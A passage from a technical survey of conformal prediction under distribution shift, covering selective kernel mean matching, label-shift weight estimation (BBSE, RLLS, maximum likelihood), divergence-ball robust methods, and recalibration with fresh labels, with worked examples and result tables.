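Some deployment inputs have almost no counterparts in the calibration data, and reweighting cannot make up for the missing data. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) leaves these inputs out. It uses kernel mean matching with a cap on the weights and adds a selection value between 0 and 1 for each deployment input. The algorithm chooses the weights and selection values together so that the weighted calibration inputs match the selected deployment inputs. A minimum average selection value stops it from rejecting nearly every input. The user keeps the inputs with high selection values, recomputes the weights for those alone and builds prediction sets only for them.

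The supporting theorem bounds the coverage error by two main terms. The first measures the remaining mismatch between the weighted and deployment inputs, and the second shrinks like 1/√(effective sample size). The constants are large: at 95% confidence, the second term alone is 31 percentage points for an effective sample size of 400, and reducing it to 3 points requires an effective sample size of more than 40,000. The first term also depends on how smoothly the score distribution varies with the input, which the user does not know.

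Laghuvarapu and colleagues tested the method on five collections of molecules. They held out the 15% of molecules furthest from the centre of each collection and kept half of these for prediction. The table gives the average distance between actual and target coverage, in percentage points, over targets from 50% to 90%.

| Property to predict | No weights | Classifier weights | Kernel mean matching | Selective version |
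|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes mutations (AMES) | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Toxicity (Tox21) | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Enters the brain (BBB) | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| Harms the heart (hERG) | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Blocks HIV | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

Kernel mean matching without selection beat classifier weights on four of the five datasets. The last column covers only the molecules that the method kept, which makes it harder to interpret. These molecules are most like the calibration data, so the other methods might also have done better on them. On the dataset for entry into the brain, coverage was still 21 points off target after the method dropped half the molecules.

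Withholding a prediction is reasonable if someone else can handle the case, as when a laboratory tests a molecule directly. If every case needs an answer, the user must report separately how many cases the method declined. Weighted conformal prediction with an accurate ratio would often give the declined cases a set containing every possible answer, which is no more useful than declining but keeps the coverage guarantee across all cases.

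### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs besides labelled calibration data | Guarantee | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped fit with a higher target | Unlabelled inputs from P and Q | Coverage for most calibration sets, if the family contains w and samples are very large | The family is wrong, or the cap is too high or too low |
| Rejection sampling | Known ratio and its maximum | Coverage for a chosen share of calibration sets | It keeps few examples, and the answer varies with the random draw |
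| Weighted threshold with a certified margin | Known ratio, its maximum and its tail average | The same | The margin is large for small samples, and rare groups make the tail average hard to estimate |
| Doubly robust calibration | Unlabelled inputs from P and Q, and a model of the scores | Coverage in large samples | Both models are wrong |
| LR-QR | Unlabelled inputs from P and Q | Approximate coverage, if the family of thresholds nearly contains w | The family is too simple, or λ is badly chosen |
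| Weights by group | Group of each case and the new proportions | Coverage up to the error in the proportions | Inputs shift within groups |
| Selective kernel mean matching | A batch of unlabelled deployment inputs | Coverage in large samples, for selected cases only | Some cases get no prediction set, and the features may not capture the shift |

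## Correcting for changed class proportions

The weights depend on the input under covariate shift, but on the class when the class proportions change. The user then has to estimate only one weight per class, however many features the input has. But deployment cases are unlabelled, so the user has to infer the new class proportions from their inputs.

Label shift is plausible when the class causes the input, as pneumonia causes shadows on an X-ray, because a cause can become more common without changing its effects. The joint density is p(y)p(x | y) before the shift and q(y)p(x | y) after it, so p(x | y) cancels from the likelihood ratio, leaving w(y) = q(y)/p(y).

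### A threshold for each candidate class

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, weight each calibration score by the ratio for its true class. The new case also needs a weight, but its class is unknown, so the method tries each candidate class y in turn. The shares are then

rᵢ(y) = w(Yᵢ) / (w(Y₁) + … + w(Yₙ) + w(y)),

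and the candidate's own share has w(y) in the numerator. The threshold for y comes from these shares in the same way as before, and the prediction set contains y if its score is at or below this threshold. Two candidates can therefore face different thresholds for the same input. If the user knows the ratios, coverage is at least 1 − α, by the weighted exchangeability argument used for covariate shift.

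The two groups of the running example can serve as classes, with weights of 0.56 for routine and 5 for hard. Suppose a calibration set has 47 routine cases and 3 hard ones, so its weights sum to 41.1. The candidate "hard" has 5/46.1, or 10.8%, of the total weight, which exceeds 10%, so its threshold is infinite and every prediction set contains it. The candidate "routine" has 1.3% of the total weight, so its threshold is finite and the set can leave it out. Under covariate shift, the same calibration data would give a hard case a set containing every possible answer.

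Podkopaev and Ramdas first simulated three overlapping classes whose proportions changed from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%. Over 1,000 repetitions, ordinary conformal prediction fell short of its target coverage, while weighting by either true or estimated ratios restored it. They then used white wines with quality ratings of 5, 6 or 7, resampled so that the proportions changed from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%. Weighting by the true ratios brought coverage close to the target, and using estimated ratios left it slightly lower. This second test was demanding because the weights of 4, 1.25 and 0.2 reduced about 100 calibration examples to an effective sample size of about 45. Both experiments changed only the class proportions, so label shift held exactly and neither tested that assumption.

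The correction matters less when the classifier is very accurate. As Podkopaev and Ramdas point out, if the classes hardly overlap, a set containing only the most likely class is nearly always right, whatever the class proportions.

### Class proportions from unlabelled inputs

Lipton and colleagues estimate the ratios from the classifier's predictions, using a method they call black box shift estimation (BBSE). Suppose that 10% of patients in the calibration data are ill, and that a classifier flags 80% of the ill (its hit rate) and 10% of the healthy (its false-alarm rate). It therefore flags 17% of all patients. In deployment it flags 45%. Under label shift the two rates stay the same, so the share π of ill patients satisfies

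0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.45, which gives π = 0.35/0.7 = 0.5.

Half of the patients are now ill, so the weights are 0.5/0.1 = 5 for ill patients and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for healthy ones. Counting the flagged patients would have given an estimate of 45% ill.

With more classes, there is one such equation for each predicted class. Let C be the confusion matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the share of all held-out labelled examples that the classifier puts in class i and that belong to class j. If μ lists the share of deployment inputs that the classifier puts in each class, then Cw = μ, so w = C⁻¹μ. This works even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate, as long as C is invertible.

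But inversion magnifies errors. If the flagged share is off by 0.02, a typical error with about 600 unlabelled inputs, the estimate of π moves by 0.02/0.7, or about 0.03. For a classifier with a hit rate of 0.55 and a false-alarm rate of 0.45, the same error moves the estimate by 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. This weaker classifier would need 49 times as many unlabelled inputs for the same precision. In the running example, if it estimates the share of hard cases as 30% instead of 50%, coverage is 83% instead of 90%.

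The confusion matrix also has estimation error. With 1,000 labelled examples, only about 100 of them ill, the hit rate of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.04, which moves the estimate by another 0.03. Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error of the weights that grows like 1/σ², where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of C. Even for a perfect classifier, σ is only as large as the smallest class proportion, so the bound is loose when a class is rare.

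Sampling error can also make an estimated weight negative, for example when the first classifier flags only 8% of patients. BBSE sets such weights to zero. A version called RLLS (regularized learning under label shifts) adds a penalty that pulls the weights towards 1, the value for no shift. The penalty makes the weights more stable, but it also makes them understate a real shift when data are scarce.

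Maximum likelihood uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its predicted classes. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, describe an algorithm that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002:

1. Start with the old class proportions.
2. For each deployment input, multiply the probability of each class by the ratio of its current estimated proportion to its old one, and rescale the results to sum to 1.
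3. Average these probabilities over all deployment inputs to get new proportions, and repeat from step 2 until they settle.

In the example with 45% flagged, suppose the model gives every flagged patient a 47% probability of illness and every unflagged patient 2.4%, which are correct for the calibration data. The estimated share of ill patients then rises from 10% to 23%, 35%, 42% and 46% over successive iterations and settles at 50%, matching BBSE. Maximum likelihood has an advantage when the probabilities vary more finely, because it can use the difference between confident and doubtful predictions. Alexandari and colleagues prove that the log-likelihood is concave, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the global one.

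Maximum likelihood requires probabilities that are accurate on the old data, and those from neural networks often aren't. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a single constant. Alexandari and colleagues found that this can leave the probabilities of some classes systematically too high, so they add a correction for each class. They also estimate the old proportions by averaging the corrected probabilities instead of counting labels, because otherwise the algorithm can estimate a shift where there is none. With these changes, maximum likelihood outperformed BBSE and RLLS on handwritten digits, small photographs and retinal scans.

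### Guarantees with estimated weights

BBSE is consistent, meaning that its weights approach the true ones as the samples grow. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that coverage with consistent weights is at least 1 − α in the limit, provided that the running total of shares, computed with the true weights, does not equal 1 − α at any calibration score. If it did, a tiny underestimate of the total would move the threshold up to the next score and a tiny overestimate would not, so the threshold might never settle.

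A result that holds in the limit doesn't guarantee coverage at a particular sample size. In the earlier two-group example, coverage is 93% if the share of hard cases is overestimated by 20 points and 83% if it is underestimated by 20 points. The average is 88%, so even errors that cancel out on average reduce coverage. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, observed the same effect in simulation. With 100 examples from each distribution, the coverage of weighted conformal prediction fell well below 90% even though the estimated weights were unbiased.

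Their remedy is to find all the weights that are compatible with the data and protect against each of them.

1. Compute a confidence interval for every entry of C and μ, strict enough that all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. Keep every nonnegative w for which C_low w ≤ μ_high and C_high w ≥ μ_low, where "low" and "high" mark the ends of the intervals.
3. For each candidate class, use the largest threshold that any of these weights gives.

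The result is in effect the union of the prediction sets for all weights in the region. It can exclude the true label only if the region excludes the true weights or the prediction set built with the true weights excludes the true label, so coverage is at least 1 − α − δ in finite samples.

How far the threshold exceeds the ideal depends on the classifier. When the true share of hard cases is 50%, the ideal threshold is 1.6. If the region allows shares between 30% and 70%, the threshold in a large sample is 1.71 and coverage is 93%. If it allows only 47% to 53%, the threshold is 1.62.

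*PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) had already built prediction sets from confidence intervals for the weights, but it computed those intervals by solving the equations step by step with intervals in place of numbers, so uncertainty builds up at every step. Li and colleagues prove that their intervals are never wider than these. In tests on news articles and images with a 90% target, using estimated weights alone gave coverage below the target when the shift was extreme. Li and colleagues' method kept coverage above the target, with smaller sets than the 2023 method. The smallest sets came from a version that checks 1,000 random points in the region instead of finding the true maximum, so the theorem does not cover it. A version that replaces the region with a surrounding box finds the maximum exactly, but its sets are larger.

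### Calibrating each class separately

A user can avoid weights by computing a separate threshold from the calibration examples of each class. Under label shift, a new case is exchangeable with the calibration examples of its own class, so each class has at least 90% coverage, and so does every mix of classes. The guarantee is exact for finite samples and needs no deployment data. In the running example, the thresholds are 0.9 for routine cases and 1.8 for hard ones.

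When "routine" and "hard" were groups identifiable from the input, the separate thresholds were lower on average than the weighted threshold of 1.6. When they are classes, a lower average threshold doesn't guarantee smaller prediction sets, because the method tests both labels for every input. Compared with the weighted threshold, the lower threshold excludes "routine" more often and the higher one includes "hard" more often. The net effect on set size depends on the scores that wrong labels receive.

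Each class also needs enough calibration examples. With a 90% target, a class with fewer than 9 has an infinite threshold and appears in every prediction set. This happens to the hard class in about one in three calibration sets of 99 examples. With 10 hard examples, the threshold is the highest of their scores, and the coverage of hard cases has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points across calibration sets. Weighting uses all 99 examples and gives a finite threshold, but it guarantees only average coverage.

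Podkopaev and Ramdas compared the two approaches on their three simulated classes. With about 350 calibration examples and no shift, separate calibration gave larger sets than ordinary conformal prediction. Under the shift, its sets were about as large as those from weighting with the true ratios. With only about 100 examples, its sets were again larger. Separate calibration is the better choice when every class has a few hundred examples, since it has little drawback and requires no estimation. With hundreds of classes and few examples of each, weighting may be the only practical option.

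### Continuous answers

A numerical answer has no classes, but the user can divide its range into bins and treat each bin as a class. Lee, Jadamba and colleagues (*Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift*, 2025) tried this on the water solubility of 9,982 compounds. They resampled the test data to favour less soluble compounds and repeated the experiment 1,000 times with a 90% coverage target. The table gives average coverage, with average interval length on a logarithmic scale in brackets.

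| Number of bins | BBSE | RLLS | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86.5% (4.35) | 88.6% (4.80) | 89.9% (5.16) |
| 15 | 84.5% (3.99) | 87.7% (4.58) | 89.5% (5.03) |
| 50 | 80.4% (3.41) | 85.9% (4.20) | 89.2% (4.95) |
| 100 | 78.2% (3.17) | 84.3% (3.93) | 85.8% (4.19) |

Maximum likelihood came closest to the target coverage and gave the widest intervals. With more bins, interval lengths varied less, which Lee, Jadamba and colleagues regard as more stable, but coverage moved further from the target with every method. A likely reason is that they had only about 2,000 labelled compounds for estimating the weights. With 100 bins, that is about 20 per bin on average, and probably far fewer in the bins for the least soluble compounds, which matter most after the shift.

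Weighting itself works for continuous answers when the ratio is known. In simulations in *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (Choi, 2026), coverage fell to 83.9% without weights but stayed at 90% with the true weights. Estimating fewer quantities also helps. *Split Conformal Prediction with Label-Shift-Adjusted Bayesian Scores* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same solubility data and assumes that the ratio is proportional to exp(βy), which leaves only β to estimate. Coverage was 88% at the strongest shift, but the comparison favors the method because the researchers generated the shift from the same formula.

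*Conformal Bayes under Continuous Label Shift* (Choi, 2026) also shows that, under this formula, every set with the exact guarantee is unbounded unless β is zero. If β is positive, the weight of a candidate answer grows without limit as the answer increases. Beyond some point, the candidate's share of the total weight exceeds α, and the set must include it however badly it fits. Practical methods therefore leave out the candidate's weight, or use the weight at the predicted answer instead, and give up the finite-sample guarantee.

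### When inputs within a class change too

Suppose half of deployment cases are hard, as before, but hard cases have become harder. Their scores are now uniform on [0, 2.5], and the first classifier's hit rate for them has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6. The classifier flags 35% of cases as hard, so BBSE estimates the proportion at 36%. The resulting threshold of 1.44 covers 79% of cases. Knowing the true proportions would raise coverage only to 82%, and separate thresholds for the two classes would give 81%. All three methods rely on the distribution of scores within each class staying the same. Class-by-class calibration on photographs failed for drawings in the image audit described earlier because that distribution changed.

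Li and colleagues encountered this problem on nuImages, a collection of driving scenes, with Singapore as the source and Boston as the target. Coverage was below 90% even with weights computed from the true class proportions, so the label shift assumption probably did not hold. Coverage with their own method stayed above 90%, but only because its allowance for sampling error happened to be large enough to compensate for the violation too. That allowance shrinks as the samples grow, so more data could make coverage worse.

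A more flexible model allows both the class proportions and the inputs within each class to change. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift*, fits such a model by choosing the shift whose implied distribution of inputs best matches the unlabelled deployment data. But different shifts can imply the same distribution of inputs, as in the construction by Han and colleagues described earlier, and then they can't be told apart with any amount of unlabelled data. Using the fitted shift to adjust the predictions as well as the weights shortened intervals by about 30% in a favourable simulation, but it substantially reduced coverage in others and did not consistently help on real data.

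Unlabelled data can still expose some violations of the label-shift assumption. BBSE has as many unknowns as equations, so its fit to the predicted classes is no evidence for label shift. But if only the class proportions have changed, calibration examples weighted by class should match the deployment inputs in every respect, including the spread of the model's confidence. A second classifier should also imply the same proportions as the first. Sometimes no valid proportions fit the predicted classes. For example, with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, label shift cannot explain a flagged share of 5% or 90%, except through sampling error.

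Passing these tests does not establish label shift, because the earlier example of coughing patients fitted label shift and covariate shift equally well. A direct check needs labels from deployment, so that the new scores in each class can be compared with that class's calibration scores. In the example with harder cases, the threshold of 1.8 covers only 72% of the hard class. Labeling about 100 randomly chosen deployment cases would give about 50 hard ones, enough to put the measured coverage of that class about four standard errors below 90%.

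## Prediction sets that hold for every distribution within a set distance

The weighting methods assume either covariate shift or label shift. A user who can defend neither assumption can make the looser assumption that Q lies within a chosen distance ρ of P, then raise the threshold until the prediction sets reach their target coverage under every such Q. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) developed this method for f-divergences. The method needs no deployment data and allows any kind of shift within that distance, but the guarantee holds only if ρ is large enough to include the actual shift.

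### The lowest coverage a shift can cause

The f-divergence of Q from P is the average of f(w) under P, where w is the likelihood ratio and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(w) = ½|w − 1| gives total variation, (w − 1)² gives chi-squared, and w ln w gives Kullback–Leibler. The distributions within divergence ρ of P form a ball of radius ρ around P. Cauchois and colleagues center the ball on the distribution of the scores. A bound on the divergence between the distributions of the raw data also bounds the divergence between the score distributions, because computing scores from data cannot increase an f-divergence.

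Suppose a threshold covers a share β of calibration scores. The lowest share z that it can cover in deployment follows in three steps.

1. Record only whether each score is covered. This cannot increase the divergence either, so β × f(z/β) + (1 − β) × f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) is at most ρ.
2. Every z that satisfies this inequality is possible. To construct a suitable Q, multiply the probability of every covered score by z/β and of every other score by (1 − z)/(1 − β).
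3. The worst-case coverage g(β) is therefore the smallest z that satisfies the inequality.

For total variation, each of the two terms equals ½|z − β|, so the inequality becomes |z − β| ≤ ρ and

g(β) = max(0, β − ρ).

Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, give this formula in work on predicting whether a robot will complete its task. For chi-squared, the terms are (z − β)²/β and (z − β)²/(1 − β). They add up to (z − β)²/(β(1 − β)), so

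g(β) = max(0, β − √(ρβ(1 − β))).

Cauchois and colleagues write 2ρ under the square root, which matches a divergence defined with ½(w − 1)². The same ρ corresponds to a different shift under each convention, so users need to know which one their software follows.

The user then finds the level β at which g(β) = 1 − α and runs split conformal prediction at that level. If the calibration scores are independent draws from P and the true divergence is at most ρ, marginal coverage is at least 1 − α in finite samples.

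### One shift, several radii

In the two-group example, the score distributions are 0.2 apart in total variation. For any finite threshold, a ball of that radius contains a distribution with at least a fifth of its scores above the threshold, so no finite threshold guarantees 90% coverage. The same happens whenever the total variation radius is at least α.

The chi-squared divergence between the score distributions is 0.84. Solving β − √(0.84β(1 − β)) = 0.9 gives a level of 99.0%. This level raises the threshold to 1.80 and deployment coverage to 95%, compared with 1.60 and 90% when the weights are known. The table adds two other descriptions of the same shift.

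| Correction | Radius | Level | Threshold | Deployment coverage | Fewest calibration examples for a finite threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known weights | None | 90% (weighted) | 1.60 | 90% | About 45 for a hard case |
| Chi-squared ball, scores | 0.84 | 99.0% | 1.80 | 95% | 102 |
| Chi-squared ball, raw data | 1.78 | 99.5% | 1.90 | 97% | 196 |
| Kullback–Leibler ball, scores | 0.225 | 99.6% | 1.92 | 98% | 235 |
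| Total variation ball, scores | 0.2 | None | Infinite | 100% | No number is enough |

Every radius here equals the actual distance of the shift, so the excess coverage comes from protecting against the other distributions in each ball. For example, in the worst distribution within the chi-squared ball, the top 1% of calibration scores become about ten times as common, while the actual shift makes the top 5% five times as common.

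Chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler balls always give a level below 100% only because they exclude distributions with scores that could never occur in calibration. If 1% of deployment scores lie beyond the range of P, both divergences are infinite, so no finite radius includes this shift. A total variation ball of radius 0.01 includes it and raises the level by only one percentage point.

If the radius is too small, the guarantee weakens gradually. With a chi-squared radius of 0.4 instead of 0.84, the level is 98.3% and guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 86%. Actual coverage in the two-group example would still be 91%, because that shift is not the worst possible.

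### Estimating the radius from old data

Cauchois and colleagues first tested a fixed radius on nine regression datasets, using random forests and a 95% coverage target. They created covariate shifts by reweighting the test data along the direction in which the inputs vary most. Ordinary conformal intervals often covered less than 95% even under small shifts. A chi-squared radius of 0.01, which raises the nominal level to about 97%, kept average coverage above the target on five datasets where the ordinary method had failed. The shifts on those five had divergences from 0.02 to 3.65, all larger than the radius, so they were much less harmful than the worst case. The radius was also roughly the median divergence of the shifts tested, which a user would not know in advance.

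Their method estimates ρ from variation within the calibration data. It uses subsets that each contain at least a share δ of the data, such as all cases whose inputs lie between two parallel planes. The threshold must cover 1 − α of the cases in every such subset, for most directions of the planes or for one chosen direction. The user can draw directions at random or use regression to find the one along which scores rise fastest. The estimated ρ is the radius that would give the same threshold.

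This procedure requires choosing δ instead of ρ. Suppose the subsets in the two-group example can contain any mix of cases. With δ = 10%, the worst subset consists entirely of hard cases, so the threshold is 1.8. The corresponding radius is 0.82, close to the true 0.84, and deployment coverage is 95%. With δ = 1/3, a value that Cauchois and colleagues use in a simulation, hard cases can make up at most 30% of a subset. The threshold is then 1.33, the radius is 0.14, and deployment coverage is only 83%.

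The estimate is reasonable if future data will resemble some sizeable part of the old data. But a lender whose records all come from good years has no subset that resembles a recession. The subsets also differ only in their inputs, so the procedure doesn't measure how much the distribution of answers for a given input might change.

Some evidence suggests that the estimate can work outside these conditions. Cauchois and colleagues applied it to new versions of three image collections, made by following or extending the original procedures. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images against a target of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images against a target of 90%. All three ways of choosing directions raised coverage without making the sets much larger, even though the new images were probably not a subset of the old kind. But images collected by repeating an old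 procedure are a mild test, so success on them is only weak evidence that the estimate would work in a recession or a pandemic.

### Weighting the inputs and keeping a ball for the rest

A single ball does not use the information in unlabelled deployment inputs. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024) therefore weights the calibration scores by the likelihood ratio of the inputs and uses an f-divergence ball only for the distribution of the answer given the input. The threshold is the weighted quantile at the level β for which g(β) = 1 − α. The method reduces to weighted conformal prediction when ρ is zero, and to the method of Cauchois and colleagues when the inputs have not shifted.

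Suppose the user in the two-group example knows the new mix and allows a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 within each group. The combined method then uses a level of 92.6% and has a weighted threshold of 1.70. A single ball large enough to include both changes has a radius of 1.81 and gives a threshold of 1.90. If nothing has changed within the groups, coverage is 93% with the combined method and 97% with the single ball.

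This advantage has two limits. The radius must hold at almost every input, so a large change confined to 1% of inputs requires a large radius everywhere. Errors in the estimated weights also weaken the coverage guarantee more than in ordinary weighted conformal prediction, because the Lei–Candès error term is multiplied by the slope of g at β. For chi-squared and a 90% target, that slope is about 1.2 at a radius of 0.01 and 1.8 at 0.1. Ai and Ren also offer a doubly robust version to reduce this effect.

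The simulation used 50 inputs, a 90% coverage target and Kullback–Leibler balls. The means of two inputs shifted, and large prediction errors became 1.59 times as likely, which is a conditional divergence of 0.01. Ordinary and weighted conformal prediction both fell short of the target. The combined method came very close to 90% when its radius was 0.01, partly because the simulated conditional shift is almost exactly the worst one that a ball of that radius allows.

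The single ball often gave infinite intervals in the same simulation. Under the largest input shift, its radius should be 0.65, which corresponds to a level of 99.994%. A finite threshold at that level needs about 17,000 calibration examples, but the simulation had 1,000.

Ai and Ren then used three applications with an 80% target:

- predicting how untreated students would have scored in an educational programme, with partly simulated outcomes and two relevant features hidden
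- predicting whether people in South Dakota earn more than $50,000, with calibration data from New York
- predicting willingness to share COVID-19 headlines in a replication of an earlier study

In all three, ordinary and weighted conformal prediction covered less than 80%, and the single ball covered far more. The combined method's coverage stayed near the target for a wide range of radii, partly because radii from 0.005 to 0.04 correspond to a narrow range of levels, from 84% to 90%.

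The first application is a causal question with hidden confounding, for which a later section describes other models.

### Small changes to many scores and large changes to a few

A slightly noisier camera may change every score by a small amount. If some scores then exceed the highest possible calibration score, the chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler divergences are infinite, however small the change. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, 2025) instead use a ball with two parameters, which allows every score to move by up to ε and then a share ρ of the scores to move anywhere.

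In the worst case, all scores rise by ε and a share ρ jumps from below the threshold to above it. If F is the cumulative distribution of the calibration scores, coverage at a threshold t is then F(t − ε) − ρ. Setting this equal to 1 − α gives

threshold = (the 1 − α + ρ quantile of the calibration scores) + ε.

In finite samples, the method uses a slightly higher quantile. When ε = 0, the ball is a total variation ball, so the set is again trivial if ρ ≥ α. When ρ = 0, it is an ∞-Wasserstein ball, which limits how far any score can move.

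Many pairs of parameters (ε, ρ) can describe the same shift. In the two-group example, for each ε up to 0.8, the smallest ball that contains the deployment distribution has ρ = 0.2 − 0.25ε.

| Largest small movement (ε) | Share that may move anywhere (ρ) | Threshold | Deployment coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | Infinite | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 1.60 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.75 | 94% |

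The pair (0.6, 0.05) gives the same threshold as known weights, but finding it requires knowing both score distributions. A user who chose 0.5 instead of 0.6 and adjusted ρ correctly would get a threshold that covers everything.

The reason is that few calibration scores lie above 1. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that raising the quantile level barely moves the threshold where scores are dense but can move it too far where they are sparse. In the two-group example, raising the level from 90% to 95% adds 0.05 to the threshold, while raising it from 95% to 99% adds another 0.8. A correction that adds a fixed amount to the threshold depends less on those few high scores. Long and colleagues also derive versions for Lévy–Prokhorov shifts whose guarantee holds for a chosen share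 of calibration sets rather than on average.

Aolaritei and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits (MNIST) and ImageNet photographs with a 90% coverage target. They added random noise of up to u to each pixel and replaced up to 5% of the test labels with wrong ones. Ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the corruption grew. The new method kept its coverage, and so did a method using a chi-squared ball whose radius they tuned by hand. The new method's prediction sets were about as large as those of the chi-squared method on ImageNet and much smaller on MNIST.

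Aolaritei and colleagues set ρ to the share of wrong labels, but ε was harder to choose. In theory, ε should be u multiplied by the largest rate at which the score can change with the input. Estimates of that rate were too high to be useful, so the team used a rate of 2, which was enough to keep coverage in their experiments. The results therefore support the method as a practical correction, but they do not show that the shifts lay inside the ball.

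Aolaritei and colleagues also tried a grid of parameter pairs on the iWildCam photographs. The best pairs reached 90% coverage with about 7 of the 182 classes in each set. Identifying those pairs required labels from the new camera locations, and they leave automatic estimation to future work.

### Planning among moving obstacles

A user can also reduce the radius by making the calibration data more like the deployment data. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this for a vehicle that must avoid two moving obstacles. The vehicle predicts their paths and keeps outside a conformal region around each prediction. It summarizes current conditions by the obstacles' average sideways speed, and a generative model produces synthetic calibration scores for those conditions. A robust correction then allows for the difference between synthetic and real scores.

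The experiment used ten simulated environments, five of which supplied training data for the generative model, and a 90% coverage target. The vehicle collided frequently when it used fixed calibration data and planned its whole route at the start. It also had some collisions when it used synthetic scores without the robust correction. With the correction, coverage reached the target and the vehicle was almost always safe in all ten environments. Replanning at every step also prevented many collisions, even when the regions covered too few of the true paths, so a low collision rate is weak evidence of good coverage.

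The radius came from either a few real trajectories or a formula based on the generative model's error on held-out data. The formula bounds an average distance (2-Wasserstein), but the correction is designed for a bound on the largest movement. A small average can still include a few large movements, so the experiments support the formula-based radius better than the theory does. For conditions without data, Rahaman and colleagues pool data from the most similar known conditions. They acknowledge that without prior knowledge the radius is a "tuning knob".

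### How much a chosen radius can support

A guarantee for every distribution within distance ρ is of little use if the user has no basis for choosing ρ. Zhao and colleagues and Long and colleagues take a bound on the shift as given. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* criticizes existing corrections for needing prior information about the type of shift to expect. Cauchois and colleagues write that perhaps the "most glaring" open question is what the right level of robustness is.

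Ai and Ren suggest estimating an upper bound on ρ using a small labelled sample from deployment. This only partly solves the problem, because divergences depend heavily on rare, high scores, and a small sample contains few of them. As with the earlier bounds, it is usually better to use the labels to measure coverage directly.

One defence of the method is that a user who applies no correction has also chosen a radius, zero. Stating the radius ρ makes the assumption visible, so others can dispute it. Ai and Ren propose reporting prediction sets for a series of radii so that users can weigh protection against set size.

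The calculation can also run backwards, from the largest threshold that is still useful to the shifts it can withstand. Suppose that in the two-group example, sets with a threshold above 1.5 are too large to use. This threshold covers 97.5% of calibration scores, so it guarantees 90% coverage up to a chi-squared radius of

(0.975 − 0.9)² / (0.975 × 0.025) = 0.23.

That number is hard to interpret by itself, but the ball includes any rise in the share of hard cases from 10% up to 31%. A user can judge whether a larger rise is plausible. If only the mix of cases can change, the same threshold maintains 90% coverage until hard cases reach 40%, so this more specific assumption extends the guarantee to a larger rise.

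This is a good way to examine a prediction set's sensitivity to a shift, but it does not justify claiming 90% coverage unconditionally. Past shifts are a natural benchmark for ρ but can be badly misleading. In Lee's supply-chain records, coverage was stable in 2018 and 2019, so a radius based on those years would have been far too small for the pandemic.

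## Recalibrating with data from deployment

Likelihood ratios and worst-case distances are substitutes for labels from deployment. A user who can obtain some of those labels can instead discard the old calibration set and run ordinary split conformal prediction on the newly labeled examples. This changes the threshold but not the model. If deployment is now stable, the new examples are exchangeable with later cases, so the usual guarantee holds whatever kind of shift came before. In the two-group example, a large new sample gives a threshold of 1.6, the same as exact weights, and the user does not need to know that the groups exist.

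### How many labels are enough

With n fresh labels, coverage follows the Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution given earlier, with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. If the scores are continuous, applying their cumulative distribution function to them gives n uniform draws on [0, 1], and the coverage from using the k-th smallest score as the threshold is the k-th smallest draw. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration points, which typically give coverage between 88% and 92% for a 90% target.

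Old data are much less useful for recalibration than fresh labels. In the two-group example, 1,000 old points with exact weights have an effective sample size of 360, and coverage varies as much as it would with about 200 fresh labels.

When the shift is small, however, recalibrating on a few fresh labels can be worse than keeping the old threshold. If the old threshold has lost 2 points of coverage, a threshold computed from 100 fresh labels will typically have coverage further from the target, and it takes about 225 labels to match the old threshold. If the loss is 19 points, even nine labels give a better threshold.

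Half of these thresholds still cover less than about 90%. To limit that risk to 5%, the user can choose a higher k. The k-th smallest score covers less than 90% only if at least k of the n scores fall below the true 90% quantile. The number of scores below that quantile follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability 0.9, so the user takes the smallest k for which the probability of k or more successes is at most 5%.

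| Fresh labels | Standard deviation of coverage, ordinary k | k for 95% confidence | Average coverage with that k | Average threshold, two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.2 points | 30 | 96.8% | 1.87 |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 96 | 95.0% | 1.80 |
| 300 | 1.7 points | 279 | 92.7% | 1.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 916 | 91.5% | 1.66 |

Testing coverage requires different labels from those used to recalibrate, because a threshold set at the 91st smallest of 100 scores covers 91 of them by construction. Fresh labels also go out of date. If true labels keep arriving, online methods can adjust the confidence level after each error, but they guarantee the target coverage only as a long-run average.

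### Enough labels for every class

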